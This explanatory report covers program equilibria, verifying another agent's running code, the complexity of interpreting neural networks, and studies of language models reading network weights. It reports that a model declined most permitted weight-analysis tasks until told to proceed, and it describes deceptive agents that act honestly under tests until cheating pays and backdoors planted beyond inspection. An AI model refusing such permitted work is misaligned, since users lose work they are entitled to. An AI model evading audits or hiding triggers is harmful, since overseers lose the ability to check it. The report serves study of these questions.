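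*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) shows that simulating programs of this type can also cooperate with FairBot. The simulating program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so if FairBot provably cooperates, the simulating program provably does too. FairBot cooperates when it can prove that its opponent will. So if FairBot's cooperation is provable, FairBot cooperates, and it follows by Löb's theorem that both programs cooperate. Programmers therefore don't need to agree in advance on whether to use proofs or simulations.

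### Which matches have a known result?

Duclaux and colleagues have formalized the theory of length-limited proof searches in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The work took about two months. AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, but the researchers designed the definitions and theorems themselves.

One of the checked results settles the match between CupodBot and DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation"), which Critch and colleagues had left open. DupocBot is their version of FairBotₖ. The two programs look like mirror images, but Critch and colleagues couldn't rely on this to show that the programs make opposite choices, because swapping C and D in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker.

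Duclaux and colleagues built a proof system in which the swap works everywhere. It represents the two actions by the numbers 0 and 1 without specifying which is which, so swapping C and D turns any proof into another valid proof of the same length. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Swap C and D throughout the match. DupocBot becomes CupodBot, CupodBot becomes DupocBot, and every choice is reversed.
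2. This is the same match with the players' places exchanged, so whatever DupocBot does, CupodBot must do the opposite.
3. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects. So DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

With the payoffs above, DupocBot gets $4 and CupodBot gets nothing, whatever limit on proof length the two share.

The same project found an error in the 2022 paper. Critch and colleagues described a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent will defect", and said that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a high enough limit, it defects against everyone. If the program can prove that it will defect, it can also prove the whole sentence, because the "if" part is false, and so it defects. By Löb's theorem, a proof that it will defect exists. The same faulty reasoning led the agent in the five-and-ten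 problem to take the $5.

Other matches remain open because they depend on one program proving that another program's search will fail. Suppose an opponent defects only if it can prove that it is facing CupodBot. Against DupocBot this search always fails, so the opponent cooperates. But DupocBot must prove this within k characters, and it may take more than k characters to prove that no text of k characters contains the proof the opponent needs. Nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. For the same reason, it is unclear whether two PrudentBots cooperate if all their searches have the same limit. Barasz and colleagues' result relied on a stronger proof system for one of the two searches, but a stronger system doesn't help when the limit is too low for the proof.

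### Seeing only part of the code

Duclaux and colleagues modeled agents with only partial access to each other by giving each program a list of programs the opponent might be, with a probability for each. Transparency measures how much the list reveals about the opponent, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (its exact identity). A program cooperates if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with is at least a chosen level of caution. The experiments used eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and four that run simulations.

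Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency rose. When the probabilities reflected how similarly programs behave and the caution level was 0.8, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47, but an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared at 0.48. In simulations where programs that earn more become more common, every population ended up cooperating at 0.48. A transparency of 0.14 was enough for cooperation at a caution level of 0.5, while only complete transparency was enough at a caution level of 1.

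These figures depend on the eight programs in the experiment and on the outcomes the researchers assumed for matches that nobody has settled. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but there was no longer a single threshold.

### Language models as players

Language models can write programs for such games and read their opponents' programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models understand the programs they read. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public Python library and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. To prevent models from relying on names that hinted at the strategy, they also removed comments and hid class names, and in another version scrambled all the names in the code.

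| Model | Original code (%) | Class names hidden (%) | All names scrambled (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3 | 87.6 | 81.7 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7 | 80.1 | 73.9 |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2 | 47.3 | 41.5 |

The models were less accurate on strategies that make random choices. All the models are now old, and the best already did well, but the test is fairly easy because a computer can find the right answer by running the strategy for ten rounds. The researchers did this to mark the models' answers.

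For the games, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used agents based on Kimi K2, an open model. Each agent wrote ten Python programs, one at a time, and each program played ten rounds against the other agent's program. Before writing the next one, the agent saw how its program had done and could read its opponent's previous program. The programs could also read each other's code while they played.

Besides the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents played the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gets a point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when the opponent takes a coin of that colour. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

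All three kinds of agent generally did best against the cooperative ones. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, according to GPT-4o's classification of the programs' tactics, but they didn't do much better than those opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model a population in which successful types spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over.

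Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe the results as approximate program equilibria. They use the term loosely, because the model compares only three types of agent, whereas in a program equilibrium no player can do better by submitting any other program. The experiment is also weak evidence that reading code produced the cooperation. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated game without reading any code. The agents writing the programs did keep responding to each other's earlier programs, since GPT-4o classified only 9.9 per cent of programs from the second onwards as unrelated to what the opponent had written before.

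### Is the code on show the code that runs?

Everything so far assumes that each program receives the code its opponent is really running. A player who could show FairBot's code while running DefectBot would get $4 against every player who is really running FairBot. Proofs about the displayed code don't prevent this, because they don't establish what the other player's computer is running.

Duclaux and colleagues consider games in which each player can always substitute a program that acts differently but looks the same to the opponent. They prove that if neither player chooses a program at random, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the ordinary game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Transparency helps only if a player can't change a program's behaviour without the opponent noticing.

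One direct way to verify an agent's code is to examine the machine running it. An inspector could attach debugging equipment to the processor, copy the memory and reconstruct the program from it. This is difficult, and the owner could still change the program afterwards or run a different version on another machine. An agent that gives a rival this much access also risks theft or sabotage.

Auditable computation would replace the inspection with logs, which each side could check at any time against the other's declared code and observed behaviour. Cryptographic methods might let an auditor confirm a long computation by checking a small part of it. But even a perfect audit shows only that the declared program ran, and another program could have been running alongside it and making the real decisions.

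One answer is to leave no computing power for a second program. If a computer can do 100 units of work per second and the declared program needs 60, the auditor can use up the other 40 by demanding solutions to puzzles that are hard to solve but easy to check. This works only if the auditor knows how powerful the computer is and how efficiently it can run the program. If the owner has secretly found a way to run the program with 30 units, the owner has 30 left for something else.

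Another proposal is to test a copy. One agent gives the other its code and current state, and the other runs them in a sandbox, a closed environment on its own hardware. It then compares the copy's responses with the real agent's for as long as it likes. Any mismatch shows that the description was false. However, a deceptive agent could also run the honest program and follow it until a decision was worth cheating on. Duclaux and colleagues note that tests deter this only if the agent can't distinguish them from real decisions. An exact time limit on answers might expose the extra computation needed for deception, but the tester would again need to know the other agent's hardware very well.

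The two agents could also build a successor together. They would agree on a compromise between their goals, build a new agent to pursue it, and hand over their resources to that agent. They would build it at a site both can watch, so each would only have to verify the code of an agent it had seen being built, not the other's code. The objection is that each agent must still trust the other to hand over everything. Either could hold back resources or secretly build a second agent that serves only its own goals. Supporters reply that the joint successor would outcompete any agent that held back, but this assumes that the successor gets most of the resources and survives long enough to use them.

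Agents that can't verify each other's code may do better to change the payoffs. In this game, a player gains $1 by defecting, whatever the other player does. If each player first gives a $2 deposit to a third party, who keeps the deposit of anyone who defects, then each does better by cooperating, and neither has to read the other's code. Both players must trust the third party, who must be able to see what each of them did but doesn't need to know which program either computer was running.

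## Why are learned weights harder to inspect than code?

The programs that cooperate by reading each other's code are a few lines long. A deployed AI system consists mostly of learned weights, and researchers still struggle to explain trained networks with a few hundred weights.

### One function, written twice

This program says which of two numbers is smaller, much as the five-line trader compares a price with a value:

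```
def smaller(a, b):
    if a < b:
        return "first"
    else:
        return "second"
```

A neural network can do the same job with ten weights:

1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1

They come from ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026), a collection of very small networks that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, published as test cases for people who try to understand networks. To use the list, a reader also needs the network's layout. It has two neurons, p and q. Each adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation known as ReLU, so ReLU(3) is 3 and ReLU(−3) is 0. The network reads a first and then b:

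1. Set p = ReLU(a) and q = ReLU(−a).
2. Replace them with p = ReLU(−p + q + b) and q = ReLU(p − q − b), using the old values on the right.
3. Give "first" the score p − q and "second" the score −p + q. The higher score wins.

The first two weights multiply a in step 1 and b in step 2, the next four connect the neurons in step 2, and the last four produce the scores. If a is 3 and b is 5, step 1 gives 3 and 0, step 2 gives 2 and 0, and the scores are 2 and −2, so the answer is "first". The method works for any two different numbers because p − q equals a after step 1, so the scores are b − a and a − b.

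ARC's researchers built this version by hand after analysing a trained network with the same layout. The trained network's weights are less tidy, and it gives the wrong answer about once in 13,000 tries.

### What the weights leave out

The ten numbers are unlabeled, like the weights of a network trained to imitate the trader. The list doesn't even include the link between the first score and the answer "first".

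The list has no stated purpose either. If a programmer typed `>` instead of `<`, the name `smaller` would reveal the mistake. The trained network makes errors because two quantities that should be equal differ by about one part in 2,000. A reader who didn't already know the task couldn't tell that the difference was a mistake.

Programmers also divide long programs into modules and test each one separately, but nothing in training favours such a division. ARC's largest worked example is a network with 432 weights and 16 neurons that finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3 per cent accuracy. The researchers found five neurons that work largely on their own, but most of the other eleven have many strong connections.

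Even within the group of five, parts and functions don't match one to one. A programmer would store the largest number so far in one variable. In the network, that number is the sum of two neurons' values. One neuron holds approximately the largest number before the latest input, and the other holds any amount by which the latest input exceeds it.

ARC judges an explanation by whether it lets someone estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, without testing the network on examples. For the ten-weight network, a handful of calculations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of random tests. The largest network the researchers think they more or less understand has 32 weights. They would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate the 432-weight network's accuracy as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

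Compiled software, the form in which most programs reach their users, also lacks comments and most names. Weights are easier to modify than compiled software, though, because more training can change a network's behaviour without anyone understanding how the network works.

### Different weights, same function

Multiplying everything that goes into a ReLU neuron by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Dividing the weights on its outgoing connections by that number cancels the change. Doubling p in the example gives this list:

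2, −1, −1, 2, 0.5, −1, 0.5, −1, −0.5, 1

Exchanging the two neurons, along with their connections, then gives another:

−1, 2, −1, 0.5, 2, −1, −1, 0.5, 1, −0.5

All three lists produce exactly the same scores. The scaling factor can be any positive number, so there are infinitely many such lists. A group of 16 neurons can also be arranged in about 21 trillion orders. Two networks that compute the same scores can therefore have completely different numbers in their files, and comparing those numbers one by one won't show that the networks are equivalent.

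These symmetries are only a minor obstacle. ARC removes the first by rescaling each neuron in the ten-weight network until its input weight is 1 or −1, and a reader could remove the second by sorting the neurons by a fixed rule. Other redundancy is harder to spot. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses a small network, with two hidden neurons, whose output always equals its input. Someone could insert it into a larger network without changing what the larger network computes, much like adding lines to a program that don't affect its output.

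### Superposition

Some neurons have one recognisable job. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers inspecting networks by hand in the mid-2010s found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by encoding each feature as a pattern across many neurons.

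Suppose a network has to record three features with two neurons, whose values here can be negative. It can assign them these patterns:

| Feature present | First neuron | Second neuron |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| A question | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| A date | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a feature, the next layer multiplies the two values by that feature's pattern and adds the results. If only French is present, this gives 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the other two, and a ReLU turns the negative results into zero. If the text is a question in French, their patterns add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and the layer gets about 0.5 for French, 0.5 for a question and 0 for a date, which is weaker but still correct. If all three features are present, the patterns cancel out and the network detects none of them.

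Superposition therefore works well when few features occur together, and it saves neurons. But it makes the activations harder to interpret, because neither neuron stands for anything by itself. One common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. The hope is that each entry will represent one feature. By mid-2024, researchers had used this method on models with billions of weights. One of the problems Barez and colleagues list is that the features can change when the autoencoder's training starts from different random numbers.

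### The limit is cost

Undecidability is a poor explanation for these difficulties. Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas a feed-forward network is very restricted because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers without any loops.

If a network's inputs have finite precision, there are only finitely many of them, and trying them all would in principle settle any question about its outputs. Two 16-bit numbers have about 4.3 billion possible combinations, which an ordinary computer could try on the ten-weight network within minutes. But a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades has 2^6272 possible versions, which is far too many to try.

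Loops make a network harder to analyze, but they don't make its behavior undecidable. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) proves that, in networks with loops whose neurons are either on or off, determining whether an output neuron will ever switch on is PSPACE-complete. This puts the problem among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Such a network is still a finite machine, so a larger computer could find the answer. The problem can become undecidable only if the network is part of a system with unlimited memory, such as an agent that can keep writing files and reading them back.

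Arbitrary code can be harder to analyse than a feed-forward network, but ordinary code is easier to read because programmers write it for other people to understand.

### Checking a network for a forbidden output

Complexity theory describes how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer does. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a polynomial-time method for one of them would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP. Most researchers doubt that such a method exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't. Even if it doesn't, NP-complete problems might not need exponential time, because a method can be slower than polynomial and still faster than exponential.

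Suppose someone has trained a network to imitate the trader and wants to know whether it can ever accept a price above its budget. Katz and colleagues consider this kind of question, where the task is to decide whether any input to a ReLU network meets a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs. This problem is NP-complete.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, trace the difficulty to the ReLUs. Each one either passes its total on or outputs zero. Guessing which ReLUs do which makes the network linear, and a standard method can then quickly find a suitable input that fits the guess or show that there is none. But n ReLUs have 2^n possible patterns. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, repair flaws in the original proof and show that the problem stays NP-hard for networks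 with one hidden layer and one output.

Katz and colleagues nevertheless verified real networks, working with 45 prototypes for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 ReLUs and so up to 2^300 activation patterns. Their method treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, lets their values temporarily break the ReLU's rule, and corrects them step by step. It considers the ReLU's active and inactive cases separately only when the corrections aren't enough. This let them prove, for example, that a network will always report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away.

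### Explaining one decision

People affected by a decision often want to know why the system made it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that uses a classifier to reject papers. An author might ask for the smallest change that would get the paper accepted, or for a few features that guarantee rejection regardless of the rest of the paper, such as small type and more than ten pages.

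Barceló and colleagues compare three kinds of classifier whose features and answers are all yes or no: decision diagrams, linear classifiers and ReLU networks. A decision diagram is a flow chart that tests each feature at most once along any path. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold.

| Question | Decision diagram | Linear classifier | ReLU network |
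| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can changing at most k features reverse the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features guarantee the decision? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Do any k or fewer features guarantee it? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some features are unknown, how many ways of filling them in give "yes"? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

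Σ₂ᵖ contains problems with one hard search inside another. Here, the outer search is for a set of features, and the inner search is for a case in which those features fail to guarantee the decision. #P contains problems of counting solutions. Researchers believe the complete problems in both classes are harder than those in NP.

Explanations can still be hard to find when they only have to be probably right. Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, ask whether k or fewer features settle the decision with at least a given probability, which is at least one half and less than one. This problem is complete for NP^PP, a class that combines a search with a probability calculation. Limiting the explanation to realistic inputs can make it even harder to find. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, show that finding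 it is then at least as hard as explaining the model that recognises realistic inputs, which may be far more complex than the classifier.

Wäldchen and colleagues proved their result for logic circuits, which compute formulas such as "(x and y) or not z". A ReLU network can simulate any such circuit, but so can a short program, so the result doesn't by itself show that weights are harder to inspect than code. The difference in difficulty depends on how much useful structure each gives the reader.

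Checking whether a system can do without one of its inputs is coNP-complete if a compact logic circuit describes the system (Simas, 2026, *Less Is Harder Than More*). But Simas was able to check a digit classifier with 16 inputs without trying all of its roughly 4.3 billion possible input combinations, because the classifier was a decision tree. Eleven inputs were enough to reproduce its answers on 510 test cases, but reproducing them on all possible combinations required fifteen.

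### Finding the part that does the work

Researchers often try to explain a behaviour by finding a circuit, a small part of the network that produces the behaviour on its own. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, study how hard this search is in feed-forward networks. One problem is to decide whether a network contains a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. This problem is NP-complete, and it becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to match the network on every input. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits that seem right in tests often fail on other inputs.

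An easier version of the problem takes only polynomial time. The goal is to find a circuit that gives the right output on one input, and to identify one neuron in it whose removal would make the output wrong. Suppose we switch off a network's neurons in a fixed order until none are left. The output is right at the start and wrong at the end, so at some point switching off one more neuron must make it wrong. We can find such a point by testing the halfway stage, then repeatedly testing halfway between a stage where the output is right and a later one where it is wrong. For 300 neurons, this takes about nine tests. The resulting circuit may still contain many neurons it doesn't need.

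All these hardness results concern the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem, but one might solve every instance that people care about. Trained networks may have structure that makes them easier to analyse, as the collision-avoidance networks did for Katz and colleagues. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility for circuit discovery, though they think the evidence so far points the other way. A developer can also choose a network that is easy to check. But an attacker can choose one that is hard to check and, under standard cryptographic assumptions, can plant some behaviours that no efficient inspection will detect.

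### Circuits with guarantees

Most methods for finding circuits test those circuits on sample inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead prove that a circuit's output stays within a chosen margin of the network's for every input in a continuous region, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given one. They join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verification program to check whether the two outputs can ever differ by more than the margin.

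They also show that a "minimal" circuit can mean four different things. In their example, a network has two inputs, x and y, which are each 0 or 1, and six parts:

- Part 1 outputs y.
- Parts 2 and 3 both output x.
- Parts 4 and 5 both output 1 if x and y differ, and 0 otherwise.
- Part 6 always outputs 0.

The network outputs 1 if an odd number of its parts do. The duplicates cancel out, so its output is always y. Each of these circuits gives the same output:

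| Parts kept | Kind of minimality | What it guarantees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Quasi-minimal | Removing some part, here part 1, breaks the circuit |
| 1, 2, 3 | Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it, though removing 2 and 3 together doesn't |
| 2, 4 | Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it |
| 1 | Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works |

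Neither of the last two circuits has a part that could be removed, but they suggest different explanations. One is that the network copies y, and the other is that it works out y from x and whether the two inputs differ. Both explanations give the correct output, so even a proven circuit may not be the only good account of how the network works.

Stronger guarantees require more computation. The number of checks grows with the logarithm of the network's size for a quasi-minimal circuit, but with its square for a locally minimal one, and each check is itself a hard verification problem. Hadad and colleagues tested their methods on vision models commonly used in verification research, but not on language models. Circuits found by sampling stopped matching the vision models after even tiny changes to the input, whereas circuits found by the new methods came with proofs.

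### Opaque agents and readable delegates

Weights are hard to read, which is a problem for the idea that advanced AI systems will cooperate by proving things about each other's code. In a short online post, Marcellino argues that the "source code" of a superintelligence is likely to be a neural network, so such proofs may take too much computation. Someone replied that this may not be true of superintelligences that emerge late in an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve AI. They might redesign themselves in a more readable form, but this is a guess.

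Others argue that agents themselves don't have to be readable. Each could write a short program to negotiate for it, and the programs could read each other in a closed environment that reveals only the agreement they reach. The agents' own code would stay secret, which removes the risk of theft. Each agent would have a reason to write a program that is easy to analyse, since the other programs could then verify that it will cooperate. People could use such programs too.

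Critics ask why the agents would keep to the agreement. An agent could send an honest delegate that knows nothing of its real plans, collect the other side's concessions, and then break its promises. Supporters concede that delegates work only if the parties expect each other to respect the result, but they regard this as a separate problem.

The critics' objection is strong when a delegate can only make promises, but much weaker when it controls what is at stake. Suppose an unreadable agent puts 100 into an account that only its delegate, the five-line trader, can spend from. A seller can read the five lines and see which offers the trader will accept without knowing anything about the agent. The seller still has to trust whoever runs the account, just as players who leave deposits have to trust the third party who holds them.

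This works best for simple deals. A delegate that pays for a finished report has to judge whether the report is good enough, and if it uses a neural network to do so, the other side is back to inspecting weights. Reading a delegate's code also doesn't show what its owner will do outside the deal.

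## How well do language models read the weights of networks, including their own?

People struggle to explain even small trained networks, but language models can now extract useful information from large weight files, often by running programs on the numbers rather than by reading them. Much of the recent work follows *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, a report published on 2 November 2026 by four MIT researchers (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues). They found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could work out what some small networks do from their raw weights, repair a faulty network and write new ones. They called this weight-space programming, in which a language model reads, writes or edits a network's weights directly, without gradient training.

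### What GPT-6 Astra did

The experiments gave Astra very different kinds of access. The computational linguist Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, listed what Astra could use in each one, and Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, sorted them by the strength of their evidence. Between them they give these results:

| Task | Weights in the network | Tools and other help | Result |
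| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | None | 4 of 4 right |
| Name the shape a network draws | 24,000 | None | 3 of 3 right |
| Repair a network that never gets a car over a ramp | 172,000 | A recording of one failure | 0 of 256 successes before, 1,024 of 1,024 after |
| Name the language a small text model writes | 7.2 million | Python | 6 of 6 right |
| Find the sycophantic model in a pair | 270 million | Python | Failed in all 4 attempts |
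| The same, seeing which words the models attend to | 270 million | Python, up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 right |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | 20,000 | None | 517 points, against 25 for a trained network |
| Improve a language model's maths | 800 million | Python, up to 50 runs on practice problems | 7.9% right before, 48.1% after |

Astra worked on existing weights without tools only in the first three rows. Whenever the network was a language model, Astra wrote Python programs to analyse the weights. Honnibal objects that the report presents two techniques as one ability. Engineers also write code to analyse and edit weights, so the results with Python are evidence of good engineering rather than of a new ability to read raw numbers.

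The task in the first row is easier than it looks, because the prompt labels what the network's inputs mean. The network sees a grid of 10 by 10 squares in five layers, and the prompt says what each layer shows, such as the player or the moving objects. That makes 500 inputs with 32 weights each, so 16,000 of the 17,253 weights connect directly to a labelled square. If the player never visits a square during training, that square's weights in the player layer stay close to their small starting values. In Breakout, the large player weights therefore form a row along the bottom, where the paddle moves. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) drew these patterns as a heatmap with three lines of Python and thinks a person could name at least three of the games from it, though Astra had to do the same calculations without running any code.

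### The edit that improved a model's maths

The last row of the table, which drew the most attention, concerns Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that often gets stuck repeating the same few lines. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, 93 per cent of its answers reached the length limit. Each of the model's layers adds its output to a running list of 1,024 numbers, and this list shifts in a consistent direction when the model loops. Astra found that direction and changed 131,072 weights in two layers to counteract the shift. The share of answers that reached the limit fell to 33 per cent, and the model's score on a test of following instructions rose from 21.0 to 62.3 per cent.

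Takehi and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed an obstacle without adding any mathematical ability. Astra barely helped Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, whose score went from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. The result may also be partly due to luck, because the researchers ran Astra only once for each limit on practice runs, and with a limit of 25 instead of 50 the maths score reached only 14.1 per cent.

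Much of the work was trial and error. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, notes that Astra spent about eight hours and 28 runs choosing which weights to change and by how much. Starting from the form of Astra's edit, Barry used a standard optimisation method to make the same choice in a couple of minutes, changing an eighth as many weights. Maier points out that Takehi and colleagues didn't compare the edit with easier ways to stop a model looping, such as changing how it picks its next word.

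### Programs turned into weights

Critics also questioned the Breakout comparison. The trained network that scored 25 points had learned through PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, over 500 million steps of play. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, 2026) cites a tuned version of PPO that reached about 679, though its scoring may differ. Astra's networks lost even to the weaker version at the other two games, narrowly in one case.

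Otherwise, Astra could still write working networks when the team repeated the experiment. Its new Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. To test whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data, the team asked for networks that play mirrored or upside-down Breakout. These averaged 515 points on both versions, while the network Astra had written for the normal game scored almost nothing on either.

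Astra seems to design a strategy and then translate it into weights. Its original Breakout network uses six neurons to compute where the ball will land and a second layer to move the paddle there. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and many are so large that the neurons they feed act as on-off switches. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to translate one of these networks back into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both wrote programs that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested.

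This is a complete success at reading a description, but the network was unusually easy to read. In trained networks, nearly every weight matters a little. Astra also did much worse at writing a network when there was no short program to translate. Its networks for recognising handwritten digits got 49.6 per cent right on average, compared with 82.0 per cent for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 96.7 per cent for ordinary training.

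### Reading or recognising

A language model may answer a question about a trained network correctly by reading the weights or by relying on its familiarity with similar networks. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tried to separate the two. He trained image classifiers with about 125,000 weights on five image datasets, pasted all the weights into a prompt, and asked Claude Opus 5.5 what each network had been trained on. Claude had no tools and wasn't given the class names.

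Given networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes, Claude correctly named the collection. It had noticed that the last layer treats outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 alike, and those are the vehicle classes in CIFAR-10's usual order. Ahmed then made two altered versions of one network. In the first, he moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, which changes the order of the answers but not how the network processes images. In the second, he shuffled the values within each block of weights, which destroys what the network has learned.

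| Version | Network's accuracy (%) | Claude's answer | Claude's confidence (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 82.36 | CIFAR-10 | 90 |
| Outputs reordered | 82.37 | CIFAR-10 | 72 |
| Weights shuffled | 7.78 | CIFAR-10 | 45 |

With the outputs reordered, Claude again found the four that belong together, so it was getting information from the numbers. But it named the classes as if they were still in their usual order. For example, it said output 2 stood for birds, when that output now stood for aeroplanes. The shuffled network can't recognise anything, so Claude's answer about that network must have come from what shuffling leaves intact, such as the size of the images and the number of outputs.

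The results were similar for the other networks. Claude named CIFAR-10 as the training data for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and for one that classified satellite images with 99.57 per cent accuracy. It labelled one of the satellite network's outputs "frog", although that output's strongest feature responded mostly to trees.

Claude's arithmetic was much better. Some layers in these networks store running averages that start at a standard value and move a tenth of the way towards each new batch of data, so 73 per cent of the starting value remains after three updates. Claude used these averages to infer correctly that one network had stopped training after about three updates. Ahmed concludes that Claude combined local calculations near the network's input and output with assumptions based on familiar datasets, and he found no sign that it followed the computation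 through the middle of the network. Most of these results come from single runs, and he didn't test Astra.

In the game test, Goworek and colleagues found that Astra and Claude both named the right game 12 times out of 12 with the real weights, but did no better than chance with shuffled ones. The game networks all have the same shape, so their shape doesn't reveal which game they play. Smaller models can do some of this too. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) reported success with an open model on a laptop, though the same model was right only 50 times out of 132 in the Turing Institute's larger test.

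To see how much Astra understood beyond the layout, the team trained networks on three games that weren't in the MIT report. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by doing nothing for a turn. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but thought the player caught moles by stepping on them. In another game, the player is an asteroid dodging shots from a spaceship. Astra described the movement almost perfectly, but called the game Frogger and never noticed that the ship was firing the shots. It did better once on a shooting game, where it reasoned that "up" and "down" must fire at targets because they had strong weights even though the player never moved up or down. An auditor would most want to know rules like these, which are also the hardest to see in the first layer.

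### What a calculator adds

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, varied a model's access to the weights separately from its ability to calculate. They trained small networks to predict deaths among simulated stroke patients and planted a made-up relationship in most of the networks. In some, risk rose once one laboratory value passed 6, and in others only when two were both high. The laboratory values had no medical meaning, so Astra couldn't infer the relationship from knowledge about strokes.

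Without tools, Astra found the relationship in all 12 runs on networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it found the single threshold in all three runs, but the combined effect in only one of three, after thinking for up to an hour. When it failed, it had worked out how the network behaves around one average patient and assumed that it behaves the same way for all patients.

Liu and Yang also checked whether Astra was just matching patterns of numbers. They rearranged the neurons of two 105-weight networks and flipped the signs of half the neurons, which changes every weight but not the function each network computes. Astra still found the same relationships at nearly the same strengths, so it can follow what a very small network computes.

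Astra became far more reliable with a tool that ran calculations. It found the relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one, with up to 38,401 weights, and never reported one in 21 runs on networks without it. It did just as well when the tool hid the weights and supplied only the network's predictions. In that case it was making up patients and seeing what the network predicted for them, not reading a description.

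This result is limited to networks that are easy to test. Even the larger ones have only about 20 inputs, and the planted effects cover a large share of patients, so a sensible set of experiments will find them. If a language model has a secret trigger phrase, nobody is likely to type it by accident, so access to the weights could reveal something that testing would miss.

Some of Astra's failures in this study were refusals to attempt the task, not failures to read the weights. With a one-sentence system instruction, it declined 17 of 21 tasks that involved looking for a biased group of patients or repairing the network, often on the grounds that the question had no unique answer. After Liu and Yang told it to choose the most defensible interpretation and continue, it declined none of 24.

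### When the weights are enough

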